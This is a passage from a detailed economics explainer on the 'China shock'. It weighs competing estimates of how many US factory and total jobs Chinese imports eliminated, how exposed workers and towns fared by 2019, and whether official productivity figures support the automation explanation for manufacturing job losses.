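The gains also depended heavily on local education. In areas with many college graduates, including much of the West Coast and many large cities, service jobs grew by more than factory jobs fell. In areas with few graduates and many factories, including much of the Midwest and South, employment shifted much less toward services, and the gains barely made up for the losses. Almost all the plants that changed their main activity were in the better-educated areas. Between 1997 and 2007, employment grew about one percentage point a year faster in those areas, and Bloom and colleagues attribute half of that gap to Chinese imports.

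These results seriously challenge the 2.37 million figure, which Acemoglu and colleagues got by scaling up a fall in total employment in exposed zones. If total employment in those zones did not fall compared with other zones, the same method would give a national loss of about zero.

The two groups disagree mainly because they measured exposure differently. Bloom and colleagues used newer industry codes and chose 1997 and 2007 because the Census Bureau surveys businesses in detail every five years and often has to estimate what a workplace does in other years. They consider these choices natural for the data but say the alternatives are not necessarily wrong. In their 2021 paper, Autor and colleagues discussed an earlier draft of this research. They could not find the general rise in service employment but did confirm the difference by education. In later work, they found that job growth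 outside manufacturing after 2010 more than made up for the lost factory jobs in exposed places, though the new jobs went mostly to people other than the former factory workers.

Both groups found the education result, so it is the more reliable one. The Census records are better for following workplaces, but the average effect on total employment before 2010 is still disputed. Bloom and colleagues also compared places with each other, so their study can't show what happened to national employment either.

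### Losses where Chinese competition was weak

Factory employment also fell substantially in the 2000s in local markets with essentially no manufacturing losses from Chinese imports, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary of research by the economists Charles, Hurst and Schwartz. The summary attributes about a quarter of the national decline to China. That figure comes from the economists' review of other estimates, so it shouldn't count as independent support for Autor and colleagues' estimate of a quarter.

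The losses in places less exposed to Chinese imports suggest that other causes, such as automation or weak demand, contributed. Imports could still explain some of these losses, because a factory in one of these places might have supplied a furniture plant in another state that competed with Chinese producers. But there would have to be many such indirect losses to explain a substantial decline everywhere.

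Charles, Hurst and Schwartz also estimate that a 10-point fall in manufacturing's share of local employment lowered the employment rate of men aged 21 to 55 by 3.7 percentage points, and that of women by 2.7 points. They found that losing factory jobs did similar harm to a local labor market whether or not China was the cause. This suggests that the damage came from losing the jobs, whatever the reason, which makes the finding relevant to other kinds of job loss.

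### Objections to the national totals

In their *Wall Street Journal* op-ed *The Real Story of the 'China Shock'*, Heckman and Fang (2025) argue that Chinese imports moved jobs between regions, causing real local losses, but slightly increased total US employment from 2000 to 2007. They put the average employment gain in exposed regions at 1.27 percent once researchers account for cheaper supplies.

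They are right that the local studies don't show a national loss. However, their evidence for a national gain has much the same weakness. It seems to come from a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues, which also compared commuting zones.

The most detailed case against the national totals is Winship's *You Autor Know* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets. Winship traces how the 2013 paper by Autor, Dorn and Hanson turned a relative effect into a national number. Chinese imports grew by $1,839 per worker between 2000 and 2007, and each additional $1,000 per worker lowered the share of people with factory jobs by 0.6 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 1.1 points, or about 2 million factory jobs. Autor, Dorn and Hanson then cut this to 982,000 to remove import growth that came from American demand. Winship points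 out that the multiplication is valid only if a place with no imports would have seen no effect.

He also lists studies that find smaller relative effects:

- Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel's corrections reduced the effect on factory employment by 55 percent. Applied to the 982,000, that would leave about 440,000 jobs.
- Better industry codes reduced it by 23 percent in the study by Bloom and colleagues. Using only the years from 1997 to 2007 reduced it by 58 percent.
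- Jakubik and Stolzenburg counted only the value added to each import outside the United States, because some "Chinese" goods contain American parts. The gap in factory jobs between a typical pair of zones shrank by 55 percent.

Winship suggests that making several of these corrections together would shrink the effect further. It might, but some of them may fix the same problem, so we can't simply multiply the reductions. He also cites Rothwell, who found an effect 21 percent smaller for 2000 to 2007. According to Marginal Revolution's *Autor, Dorn, and Hanson respond on the China trade shock* (2017), Autor, Dorn and Hanson had already answered Rothwell in an eight-page response, calling his main criticism "unfounded."

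Winship also objects that some of the jobs would have disappeared even without the China shock. If Chinese furniture had stayed expensive, American stores might have bought from Vietnam, or American factories might have automated sooner. This is a good point, though other low-wage suppliers were small. In 2010 China provided 23.4 percent of US manufacturing imports, while Bangladesh and six low-income countries in Southeast Asia together provided 2.6 percent. Their exports could have grown faster without Chinese competition, but probably not fast enough to replace China's within a few years.

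His argument from long-run trends is weaker. He calculates that the share of working-age people in manufacturing fell by 1.9 percent a year from 1969 to 1999 and 2.0 percent a year from 1999 to 2019, and sees no obvious break. But the second period combines a steep fall up to 2010 with a partial recovery in the number of jobs afterward, so its average hides the steep fall that the China shock is meant to explain.

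In a 2025 social media thread, the economist Joseph Steinberg notes that one could equally well describe Autor and colleagues' results as less exposed regions gaining jobs relative to more exposed ones. Neither description shows what happened in the average region. He argues that measuring the national effect requires a general equilibrium model, which is a set of equations for the whole economy in which wages, prices and employment in every region affect one another.

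Steinberg points to a model by Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), in which the China shock caused 16 percent of the lost manufacturing jobs but increased total employment. He says he and his coauthors found something very similar. The 985,000 lost factory jobs in the 2016 paper are 17 percent of the decline it studied, so the two methods' estimates are much closer for factory jobs than for total employment.

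Models can estimate the missing national total, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on their assumptions about how people find new work. A model that assumes everyone who wants a job soon finds one will show little or no national job loss, however many factories close.

Autor and colleagues tested part of the objection in their 2021 paper by adding a measure of the import competition facing other zones, with more weight on large or nearby zones. Competition elsewhere had only small and imprecisely estimated effects on local employment, and the main results barely changed. This is some evidence against large spillovers between neighboring areas, but the test can't detect a benefit that reached every zone equally, such as cheaper goods.

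Even the larger totals can seem small beside normal turnover. National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the “China Shock”* (2024) compares a loss of 200,000 jobs a year with the five million workers who leave their employers in a typical month. But the 200,000 is a net loss, much of it in a limited number of places, while many of the workers who leave their employers quit for other jobs and are usually replaced.

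### Exports and cheaper goods

AEI's *The China Shock, Revisited (Again)* (2025) reports that when researchers compared industries, the jobs created by growth in US exports to all countries made up for almost all the jobs lost to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2011. The gains and losses also roughly balanced when they compared regions.

Trade as a whole may therefore have had little effect on the number of jobs. The evidence is weaker for trade with China, because most of those exports went elsewhere and many would have grown anyway. Autor and colleagues note that Feenstra and coauthors found no effect on manufacturing employment from exports to China alone.

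The gains to consumers are probably larger than any gain in jobs. Heckman and Fang cite an estimate that each percentage point of additional Chinese imports lowered US consumer prices by about 1.9 percent, and that consumers gained $411,000 for every factory job lost. If imports eliminated a million factory jobs, the gain would be $411 billion, or nearly $1,400 for each of roughly 300 million Americans. Lower-income families benefited most as a share of their spending, because they buy more of the goods that China makes cheaply.

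A laid-off furniture worker benefits from cheaper clothes like everyone else, but the savings don't come close to replacing a paycheck. According to the Stanford SCCEI brief, Autor and colleagues tested whether whole areas gained or lost on average after accounting for lower prices. They assumed that trade with China lowered consumer prices by 1.25 percent, which is at the high end of the estimates they considered. Even so, average real income fell in 82 commuting zones with 6.3 percent of the population. This implies that most Americans lived in areas that did not lose on average.

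Models that add up all the effects also tend to show a national gain. The AEI article describes one by Huang, Kleinman, Liu and Redding, covering 1960 to 2020, in which China's growth reduced America's share of the world economy but left Americans better off overall. Such a gain can occur alongside job losses because it measures what people can buy in total, regardless of how many of them work.

### The main estimates

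The estimates below measure different things, so the lowest and highest don't form a range. The evidence that Chinese imports reduced factory employment is fairly strong, and factory employment fell even in some models where total employment rose. It is much less clear whether the imports reduced the total number of American jobs.

| Source | Period | Quantity measured | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
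| Autor, Dorn and Hanson's 2013 paper | 2000–2007 | Factory jobs | 982,000 lost | Commuting zones, scaled up to the country |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | Factory jobs, direct losses only | 560,000 lost | Industries |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | Factory jobs, including suppliers | 985,000 lost | Industries and their suppliers |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | All jobs, including suppliers | 1.98 million lost | Industries and their suppliers |
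| Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | All jobs, including local spillovers | 2.37 million lost | Commuting zones, scaled up to the country |
| Autor and colleagues, working paper | 2001–2019 | Share of working-age people with factory jobs | 59.3% of the fall | Commuting zones, scaled up to the country |
| Autor and colleagues, published version | 2000–2019 | Share of working-age people with factory jobs | 55% of the fall | Commuting zones, scaled up to the country |
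| Charles, Hurst and Schwartz | 2000s | Manufacturing decline | About a quarter | Review of other estimates |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1997–2007 | All jobs in more exposed zones compared with less exposed ones | About zero on average | Commuting zones, using Census records |
| Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro | 2000–2007 | Factory jobs | 16% of the loss, with total employment up | General equilibrium model |

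## What happened to exposed workers and towns by 2019

By 2019, the commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had gained more jobs than they had lost, compared with other zones, but few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Much of the earlier research revealed little about who got the new jobs because it relied on surveys that count how many people in a place have jobs each year but don't follow individuals over time.

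Suppose a furniture plant closes and lays off 100 people. Fifteen years later, a clinic and a supermarket in the same town employ 120 people, ten of whom used to work at the plant. The town has 20 more jobs than before, but we don't know what happened to the other 90 furniture workers. They may have retired, found work elsewhere or given up looking.

### Following places and people separately

For *Places versus people* (2025), Autor and colleagues used state unemployment insurance records, which list what each employer paid each worker every quarter. The Census Bureau gives each person a permanent identifier, so the economists could see when someone left a furniture plant for a supermarket, or for a plant in another state. They added census, survey and tax data on age, sex, education, race and country of birth.

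The records cover nearly all private-sector employees aged 18 to 64 in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. People who become self-employed or move to a state that isn't covered, such as Alabama or Mississippi, disappear from the records and so seem to have stopped working. But the economists checked tax returns and found that the large majority of people who disappeared were out of work.

They measured exposure much as in their earlier work and again compared zones with similar amounts of manufacturing. They report results per standard deviation of exposure, a common measure of how much zones differ from the average. A shock of that size is large, but in an essay on the study, Autor and colleagues report that 36 percent of factory workers faced one at least as big. Below, a "highly exposed" zone is one standard deviation more exposed than average.

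Employment in a zone can change through four channels:

- People who had no job in 2000 start work, or people who had one stop working.
- People change sector, moving between factories and other local employers.
- People change place, taking a job in the zone after working elsewhere in 2000, or the reverse.
- People age into or out of the workforce. This covers everyone who was under 18 in 2000, wherever they lived then, and everyone who had passed 64 by 2019.

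The four channels add up to the total change in employment. The table applies the study's estimates to a highly exposed zone that had 100,000 working-age people in 2000. It shows how the zone's employment had changed by 2019, compared with a zone of average exposure.

| Channel | Factory jobs | Other jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or stopping work | −110 | +730 | +620 |
| Changing sector within the zone | −200 | +200 | 0 |
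| Changing place | −170 | −120 | −290 |
| Aging into or out of the workforce | −900 | +2,680 | +1,780 |
| **Total** | **−1,380** | **+3,490** | **+2,110** |

The zone lost about one in seven of its factory jobs. More than half of that loss was among people who were under 18 in 2000, 750 fewer of whom had factory jobs in 2019.

Layoffs still mattered. In the first few years after 2000, factory workers who stopped working accounted for about a third of the decline. A 50-year-old who lost a factory job in 2003 would have been over 64 by 2019 and out of the count even without the layoff, so the lost job appears in the 2019 figures as one that a younger person never got.

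Workers changing sector account for only about 14 percent of the fall in factory jobs and 6 percent of the growth in other jobs. Fewer people moved away, with about 290 staying who would otherwise have taken jobs in other zones. Migration still reduced the zone's workforce, because 580 fewer people moved in from jobs elsewhere.

About 1,040 more people who had no recorded job in 2000 were working in the zone by 2019. Many were immigrants in their first US job. Another 420 people had stopped working, nearly all of whom had worked outside manufacturing. The economists think this happened largely because immigrants returned home.

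### More jobs but a lower employment rate

The recovery took more than a decade. In 2010, the highly exposed zone had 840 fewer factory jobs than it would have had with average exposure, and only 520 more jobs of other kinds. Other jobs then grew quickly and made up for the factory losses by 2013. By 2019, the zone had 2,110 more jobs overall than it would have had with average exposure, but its employment-to-population ratio was still about one percentage point lower.

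Both results can be true because the working-age population grew faster than the number of jobs. Suppose 75,000 of the zone's 100,000 working-age people had jobs in 2000, a ratio of 75 percent. If the zone then gains 2,100 jobs and 4,200 working-age people, the new ratio is:

77,100 ÷ 104,200 = 74.0 percent

The size of the drop depends heavily on population growth. In the main estimate, the working-age population of a highly exposed zone grew about 5 percent more than that of an average zone by 2019. When the economists controlled for earlier population growth, or for the 1990 age mix, the difference fell to about 3 percent. With 3,000 extra people instead of 4,200, the ratio in the example would be 74.9 percent, hardly lower than at the start.

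The estimates for 2019 are also imprecise. The loss of factory jobs and the growth in other jobs by then are statistically significant, but the gain in total jobs is only just significant, and the fall of 0.98 percentage points in the employment rate is not. The fall of 1.36 points in the employment rate by 2010 is significant, so it is fairly clear that exposed places had lower employment rates in 2010, but less clear that they still did in 2019.

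Autor and colleagues have two pieces of evidence that the new arrivals would not have come without the China shock. First, exposed zones did not start out with unusually many children who would soon reach working age. Second, their population aged 18 to 24 fell by 1 to 2 percent relative to other zones in the first five or six years, and only later grew faster. This suggests that something changed after the shock, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for immigrants and retirees to choose these places in the 2010s.

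These places may have attracted people despite their shrinking export industries because older factory workers stayed and retired there. Social Security and Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, then brought in money from outside. When a retired furniture worker has a knee operation, Medicare helps pay a local nurse. The nurse may have moved to the town for the job, and her children need teachers. Low rents and empty commercial buildings may also have helped. The economists have not tested this explanation, but it fits the growth they found in the numbers of older people and children, and in health and education jobs.

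### Who took the new jobs and what they paid

Health and education added 1,590 jobs in the highly exposed zone, more than any other sector. Grocery stores and supercenters added 600, and restaurants 400.

Women gained 1,540 of the 2,110 net new jobs, and college graduates of both sexes gained 1,920. Women did better because they took most of the jobs in the growing industries. They had lost about as many factory jobs as men, even though men held 68 percent of factory jobs nationally in 2000. One reason is that the textile industry, which employed many women, had shrunk sharply.

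Hispanic workers and workers of other races, mainly Asian Americans, account for the entire net gain. Employment of white workers was almost unchanged, and employment of Black workers fell slightly. The economists conclude that US-born white and Black workers without degrees bore almost all the net losses. The point estimates match this conclusion, but by 2019 neither group's loss was statistically significant.

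Workers aged 40 to 64 made up 1,670 of the net gain, even though many young people started work. These young entrants were mostly US-born Hispanics and immigrants. Far fewer young US-born white and Black people started work in these zones than otherwise would have, which offset much of the increase in young entrants. Meanwhile, older white workers became less likely to leave.

To compare pay, the economists divided all US workers in 2000 into three equal groups by earnings. They used the same cutoffs, adjusted for inflation, for later years. The table shows the changes by 2019 in the zone with 100,000 people.

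| Earnings | Factory jobs | Other jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | −230 | +1,540 | +1,310 |
| Middle third | −570 | +1,250 | +680 |
| Top third | −580 | +700 | +120 |

More than 60 percent of the net gain was in the lowest-paid group. The change was worst for workers without a college degree, who lost 790 jobs in the top third and gained 770 in the bottom third. Factories had paid these workers better than other employers did. In 2000, 40 percent of factory workers without degrees earned enough for the top third, compared with 23 percent of those who worked elsewhere. College graduates in the exposed zone gained 920 top-third jobs.

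Low earnings could reflect who took the jobs, since many of these workers were new to the workforce. So the economists also compared what each industry pays with what similar workers would earn in other industries. In 2000, 84 percent of factory workers were in industries that paid better than average by this measure, compared with 39 percent of other workers. All the net job growth in exposed zones was in industries that paid worse than average, so the new jobs were probably worse regardless of who held them.

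### What happened to the factory workers of 2000

The economists also followed people who had factory jobs in 2000, leaving out anyone who had since passed 64. One standard deviation more exposure in a worker's zone lowered the share with any job by about 1 percentage point by 2010. By 2019 the effect had shrunk to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Where they worked had changed more:

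| Situation in 2019 | Effect of one standard deviation of exposure (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Working outside manufacturing in the same zone | +2.49 |
| Working in another zone | −1.63 |
| Working in manufacturing in the same zone | −1.19 |
| **Working anywhere** | **−0.33** |

The 2.49 points are a percentage of factory workers, who were only about 10,600 of the zone's 100,000 working-age people. That is about 260 people at most, before subtracting those who had passed 64, which is consistent with the small role of sector changes in the zone as a whole. The zone gained 3,490 jobs outside manufacturing, so the great majority must have gone to other people.

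The fall in moves to other zones is the most surprising result, since many trade models assume the opposite. After losing income, people may have depended more on nearby family and friends, or been unable to afford a move. Government benefits and falling local housing costs may have made staying easier. The places they would have moved to may also have been struggling. A furniture worker in North Carolina might once have taken a job at a furniture plant in Virginia, but that plant faced the same Chinese competitors.

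The study can't determine which of these mattered most. Among all workers in exposed zones, only white workers became less likely to leave for jobs elsewhere, while Black, Hispanic and Asian American workers became more likely to, so an explanation that applies equally to everyone is incomplete. The records also show where people work but not where they live, so someone who moved to Atlanta and didn't find a job there counts as out of work, not as having moved.

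### Why low earners lost more

Workers who had jobs in 2019 had not necessarily recovered. The best evidence on lost pay comes from *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014), which used Social Security records to follow about 508,000 people from 1992 to 2007. All of them had worked steadily in the four years before 1992.

This study measured exposure by the industry a person worked in at the start, so it can compare a furniture worker with a meatpacker in the same town. Over the 16 years, factory workers at the 75th percentile of exposure earned a total of 46 percent of one year's starting pay less than similar workers at the 25th. For someone who started on $30,000 a year, that is about $14,000.

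Results varied widely around the average. The next table divides people into thirds by their starting pay relative to others of the same age. As before, it compares the 75th and 25th percentiles, with figures given as percentages of one year's starting pay.

| Starting pay | At the original employer | At other manufacturers | Outside manufacturing, or industry unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
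| Bottom third | −59 | +6 | −69 | −122 |
| Middle third | −57 | +18 | −28 | −66 |
| Top third | −61 | +15 | +45 | −1 |

All three groups lost about the same share of pay at their original employer, so companies do not seem to have protected their best-paid staff. High earners then recovered nearly all of the loss, mostly by leaving manufacturing. Low earners lost more than a year's pay in total, because they earned little extra at other manufacturers and much less outside manufacturing than similar workers from less exposed industries. The estimates of high earners' individual gains are imprecise, but the difference between the totals for high and low earners is unlikely to be due to chance.

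Most of the low earners kept working. The number of years in which they had any earnings hardly changed, but they earned less each year. The records show only annual earnings, so this could mean lower hourly pay, months without a job, or fewer hours.

Autor and colleagues found that workers who left an exposed industry often moved to another exposed one. A furniture worker who took a job making toys, for example, soon faced Chinese competition again. Low earners were especially likely to stay in manufacturing, possibly because even a shrinking factory paid them better than a store would.

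Exposed workers who had been with their employer for less than five years lost about a full year's pay, while those who had been there longer lost about 12 percent of a year's pay. Disability benefits replaced only about 5 percent of the income that exposed workers lost.

The 2025 study also found the largest effects among low and middle earners. Among factory workers who had been in the bottom third in 2000, one standard deviation of exposure lowered employment in 2019 by 0.88 percentage points and the likelihood of earning enough for the top third by 1.56 points. For middle earners, the effects were 0.57 and 1.92 points. Most of the middle earners who missed out on the top third still had factory jobs in the same zone, but their pay had grown less than it otherwise would have.

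In the 2025 study, high earners' employment also fell in the first decade, but less than that of the other two groups, and it had nearly recovered by 2019. In the 2014 study, high earners lost almost no total earnings.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 2014 estimate for high earners is too imprecise to rule out a loss of nearly 30 percent of a year's pay. Its data stop in 2007, before the Great Recession, which would have made lost jobs much harder to replace. The 2014 study also compares industries, while the 2025 study compares places. An engineer at a furniture company might easily find work in another industry if the local economy is healthy, but not if many nearby employers are cutting jobs at once.

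If high earners did well mainly because they could leave manufacturing, high pay would offer less protection against a shock that affected many sectors at once. AI could be such a shock, since similar office jobs exist in almost every industry.

### Health, families and voting

Imports also seem to have affected health and family life. Pierce and Schott, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that deaths among working-age adults rose in US counties more exposed to trade with China. Most of the increase came from drug overdoses among men. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that children in exposed places became more likely to live in poor, single-parent households. They connect this to the decline of factory work, which made young men less attractive as husbands. Import competition also reduced local tax revenue and public services, which could have made these problems worse.

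Much of this evidence ends around 2007. Employment in the exposed places has since recovered, but Autor and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the effects on health and poverty have lasted. Children there are a particular concern because growing up in poverty could affect them long after the local job market improves.

More exposed areas mostly shifted to the right politically. Over the first two decades of the century, they became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, often in place of moderate Democrats, and Fox News gained viewers there. Researchers have found similar shifts toward nationalist parties in Germany, France, Italy and other European countries, so the American result is less likely to be due only to something particular to US politics.

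These are relative effects, so they can't show how much of the national shift was due to imports or whether imports decided a particular presidential election.

Autor and colleagues suggest that the changing workforce contributed to the political reaction. White men without degrees saw their own prospects worsen, and soon afterward many immigrants arrived. The study estimates that the odds of a worker aged 40 to 64 being a US-born white man without a degree fell by about 8 percent per standard deviation of exposure. The essay overstates this as a fall of 8 percentage points in the group's share of those workers. If the group made up 25 percent of workers, an 8 percent fall in the odds would reduce its share to about 23.5 percent. People might still notice a change that small alongside the loss of factories, but it supports the explanation less than an 8-point fall would.

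President Trump promised that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 would bring back factory jobs, but the promised job growth did not happen and consumer prices rose. Even so, people in areas whose industries the tariffs protected became less likely to identify as Democrats and more likely to support Trump in 2020, which suggests that voters may respond to more than their own job prospects.

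## The computer industry and the claim that productivity growth cut factory jobs

Chinese imports explain only part of the fall in factory jobs, and many economists have attributed most of the rest to automation. Their main evidence was the official figures for output, adjusted for inflation. By this measure, manufacturing grew almost as fast as the private sector from 1979 to 2000. It grew somewhat faster from 2000 to 2007, while factories cut 3.4 million jobs. Factories appeared to be making more with far fewer people, which suggested that machines had replaced workers.

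People who say productivity growth cut factory jobs usually compare factories with farms. People eat only so much, so when machines made farmers more productive, the country needed fewer of them. The comparison holds only if people also want a limited amount of furniture, clothing and cars. Otherwise, factories that become more productive may sell enough extra goods to keep all their workers or even hire more, as Marlin did.

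Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, argues that this case for automation rests on a misreading of the official figures.

### The 88 percent figure

The best-known estimate supporting the productivity explanation comes from Hicks and Devaraj (2015), in *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America*. They attributed 87.8 percent of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to productivity growth and 13.4 percent to trade, with growth in domestic demand offsetting 1.2 percent.

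They began by asking how many workers factories would have needed to produce 2010's output at 2000's productivity. Output per worker had risen by 67.5 percent, so:

12.1 million × 1.675 = 20.3 million workers

20.3 million − 12.1 million = 8.2 million jobs "not filled" because of productivity

(Their employment figure for 2010 is a little higher than the 11.5 million in the BLS payroll survey.)

The 8.2 million figure is far more than the 5.6 million jobs factories actually lost. Hicks and Devaraj say it is only an illustration, because customers would have bought fewer goods without the productivity growth.

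Hicks and Devaraj got the 87.8 percent from an equation that divides each industry's job losses among productivity, trade and domestic demand. Its results are hard to reconcile with the first calculation. Output per worker in furniture rose by only 5.6 percent, which accounts for about 22,000 of the industry's 328,000 lost jobs, or 7 percent. Yet the equation attributes 81 percent of the losses to productivity. Hicks and Devaraj adjusted the productivity figures for changes in purchased materials, but they say this mostly made the figures slightly smaller, so the adjustment can't explain the gap.

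Their estimate for trade, about 750,000 lost factory jobs, is less unusual. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute 985,000 lost factory jobs to Chinese imports over a slightly longer period. The main disagreement is over what caused the other losses.

In *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, Campbell (2017) points out a more basic problem, which is that Hicks and Devaraj start in 2000, but productivity had been growing before then without a collapse in employment. The table's growth rates come from *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth* by Gordon and Ryu (2026), who corrected the official price data.

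| Growth per year | Output | Output per hour | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2000 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2000–2010 | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.0% |

Productivity grew only slightly faster after 2000, but output growth, which had been fast enough to offset productivity growth, slowed sharply. Arithmetically, hours worked would have risen after 2000 if productivity had stood still, but productivity growth doesn't explain why the job losses began when they did.

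Hicks defended his conclusion in an interview, IB's *Debunking Trump on trade*, saying he thought all economists would give productivity the larger role.

### How a faster computer becomes more output

Statisticians can't add chairs to computers, so they measure each industry's output by the dollar value of its sales, adjusted for price changes. If this year's $1,000 computer is twice as good as last year's $1,000 computer, they treat the price as having fallen by half, so the same sales count as twice as much output. In Houseman's example, buyers are willing to pay 15 percent more for a faster model, so 100 new computers count as 115 old ones.

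Houseman thinks the agencies are right to do this, since better computers are worth more to their users. But a computer that is twice as fast doesn't necessarily take half as many workers to build. She argues that the industry's productivity growth came mostly from research and development that improved the products, and had little to do with automation, because computer and chip factories had automated production many years earlier.

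An invented example shows how much one industry can distort the total. Suppose a country's factories employ 1,000 people. One hundred make computers, which are 10 percent of output, and the rest make furniture, food and other goods. Over ten years, half of computer production moves to Asia, and the remaining 50 workers make half as many computers as before. Each new computer counts as eight old ones, so measured computer output quadruples. Nothing changes in the other industries.

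| | Computers | Other industries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Output ten years later | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Workers at the start | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Workers ten years later | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Change in output per worker | +700% | 0% | +37% |

Total output rises by 30 percent and output per worker by 37 percent, although nobody makes more items than before. At the original productivity, an output of 130 would take 1,300 workers, so the first method Hicks and Devaraj used would show 350 jobs "not filled" because of productivity. In fact only 50 jobs disappeared, all because production moved abroad. (Official statistics give computers less weight as they become cheaper, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.)

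In their real figures, computers and electronics similarly account for 3.9 million of the 8.2 million jobs, although the industry employed only about 1.8 million people in 2000. Houseman calls this result "absurd."

### Manufacturing without computers

Houseman recalculated the official figures without the computer and electronics industry, which produces about 13 percent of manufacturing's value added. The next table shows manufacturing output growth as a percentage of growth in the whole private sector.

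| Period | Official figures | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 99% | 94% |
| 1979–2000 | 97% | 45% |
| 2000–2016 | 63% | 12% |

Computers made little difference to growth in manufacturing output before 1979. After that, the rest of manufacturing grew much more slowly than the overall economy, and from 2000 to 2016 its output rose by about 0.2 percent a year. Measured output of computers and electronics rose by 19,257 percent between 1977 and 2016, compared with 45 percent for all other manufacturing.

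She then looked at why employment grew more slowly in manufacturing than in the private sector as a whole. By definition, either manufacturing's output grew more slowly or its output per worker grew faster. The table shows how much of the difference in job growth comes from output per worker.

| Period | Official figures | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–2016 | 85% | 39% |
| 1979–1989 | 81% | 52% |
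| 1989–2000 | 114% | 19% |
| 2000–2007 | 104% | 75% |
| 2007–2016 | 33% | −2% |

(A figure above 100 percent means that manufacturing output grew faster than the private sector's, so productivity accounts for more than the whole difference.)

Over the full period, removing the computer industry cuts productivity's share from 85 percent to 39 percent. This is a strong argument against the view that the official totals show automation caused manufacturing's long relative decline.

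Excluding computers weakens the claim less for 2000 to 2007, when factories lost most of the jobs. Without computers, productivity still accounts for 75 percent of the difference in those years. The car industry gives one reason to doubt that automation caused all of the productivity growth. The number of vehicles built in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year, while the industry's official output rose by about 3.5 percent a year. Houseman thinks adjustments for better cars explain a good part of this gap, and that moving parts production and some assembly abroad probably contributed. Her case for these years depends mainly on a second argument, that output per worker can rise for reasons other than automation.

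### Other reasons output per worker can rise

Imports can raise an industry's average productivity by closing its weakest plants, as with the two basket lines. Clothing may be a real example. Gordon and Ryu report that output per hour in the industry rose by 5.1 percent a year between 1987 and 2005, but only because hours fell by 6.9 percent a year while output fell by 1.8 percent. They suspect that plant closures explain part of manufacturing's productivity growth after 2000, and possibly most of it. Their data are totals for whole industries, so Gordon and Ryu can't measure the share.

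Houseman describes a study of the furniture industry by the economist Thomas Holmes. Making wooden bedroom and dining furniture takes a lot of skilled handwork and is hard to automate. Between 1997 and 2007, most of the large American plants that made it closed, and employment fell by half. Holmes looked into two very large plants that survived. One had mechanized the finishing and made furniture for customers to assemble themselves. The other imported all its wooden furniture from China and made some upholstered furniture with fabric cut and sewn there. Only the first plant had automated anything, but the changes at both would raise measured output per worker.

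Switching to imported parts can also make measured productivity growth too high. Suppose a furniture maker pays an American supplier $10 for a set of hinges, then switches to a Chinese supplier that charges $6. Price indexes track each supplier's prices separately, so they miss the $4 drop. The factory then appears to use 40 percent fewer hinges to make the same cabinet, and its value added seems to rise. This error is probably small. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Houseman and others that it added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to measured productivity growth.

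Contracting out raises output per worker in a simpler way. If a factory with 100 employees replaces its ten cleaners with a cleaning company, it makes the same goods with 90 employees, and output per worker rises by 11 percent. In the 1990s, factories used many more workers from temporary help agencies, who appear as service workers in the official figures. Manufacturing employment fell by 4 percent between 1989 and 2000, but with these workers included it rose by 1.3 percent. Houseman thinks contracting out played a fairly small role in the job losses after 2000.

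None of this measures how many jobs automation eliminated. Gordon and Ryu's figures imply that output outside the computer industry was about the same in 2010 as in 2000, while employment there fell by roughly a third, so output per worker there must have risen by about half. Automation could well explain some of that increase, including automation by companies trying to survive Chinese competition. The productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that automation had only a small effect, just as Houseman has shown they are poor evidence that it was the main cause of the job losses.

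More direct evidence comes from a 2014 study by Acemoglu, Autor and others, which Houseman also cites. They found that, outside the computer industry, manufacturers that invested heavily in information technology had somewhat faster productivity growth in the 1990s, but the advantage faded in the 2000s, just as factory employment collapsed. Where productivity did rise quickly in these industries, output fell and employment fell even faster. If new technology had cut costs, output should have risen. The study covers only information technology, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from other machines.

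### Revisions since 2018

Newer research suggests that the official figures understate quality improvements, including outside the computer industry. Atalay and colleagues compared the price indexes that statisticians use for consumer spending with those they use for factory output. The consumer indexes adjust for quality in many more products. Between 1997 and 2023, for example, the consumer index for televisions fell 15.4 percent a year, while the factory index for audio and video equipment fell only 1.1 percent a year.

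Atalay and colleagues studied total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs, including labor, machinery and materials. In the official data, nearly all of manufacturing's growth in this productivity since 1987 came from computers and electronics, which supports Houseman. But if the consumer indexes are right, the official data understate manufacturing's productivity growth by about 0.65 percentage points a year. The corrected rate would be 2.0 percent a year from 1997 to 2009 and 0.5 percent from 2009 to 2023. They warn that the method is indirect and that the consumer indexes could be the ones that are wrong.

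The correction comes from counting better televisions and other products as more output. It makes American manufacturing look healthier, but it gives little support to the claim that automation cut jobs, because a better television may take just as many workers to make.

Gordon and Ryu used most of these corrections, with separate ones for computers, and still found that output in the rest of manufacturing grew by only 0.1 percent a year between 2000 and 2010. Output grew least in the industries where imports had gained the most. The correlation of −0.69 fits a trade explanation, although weak industries could also have drawn in more imports.

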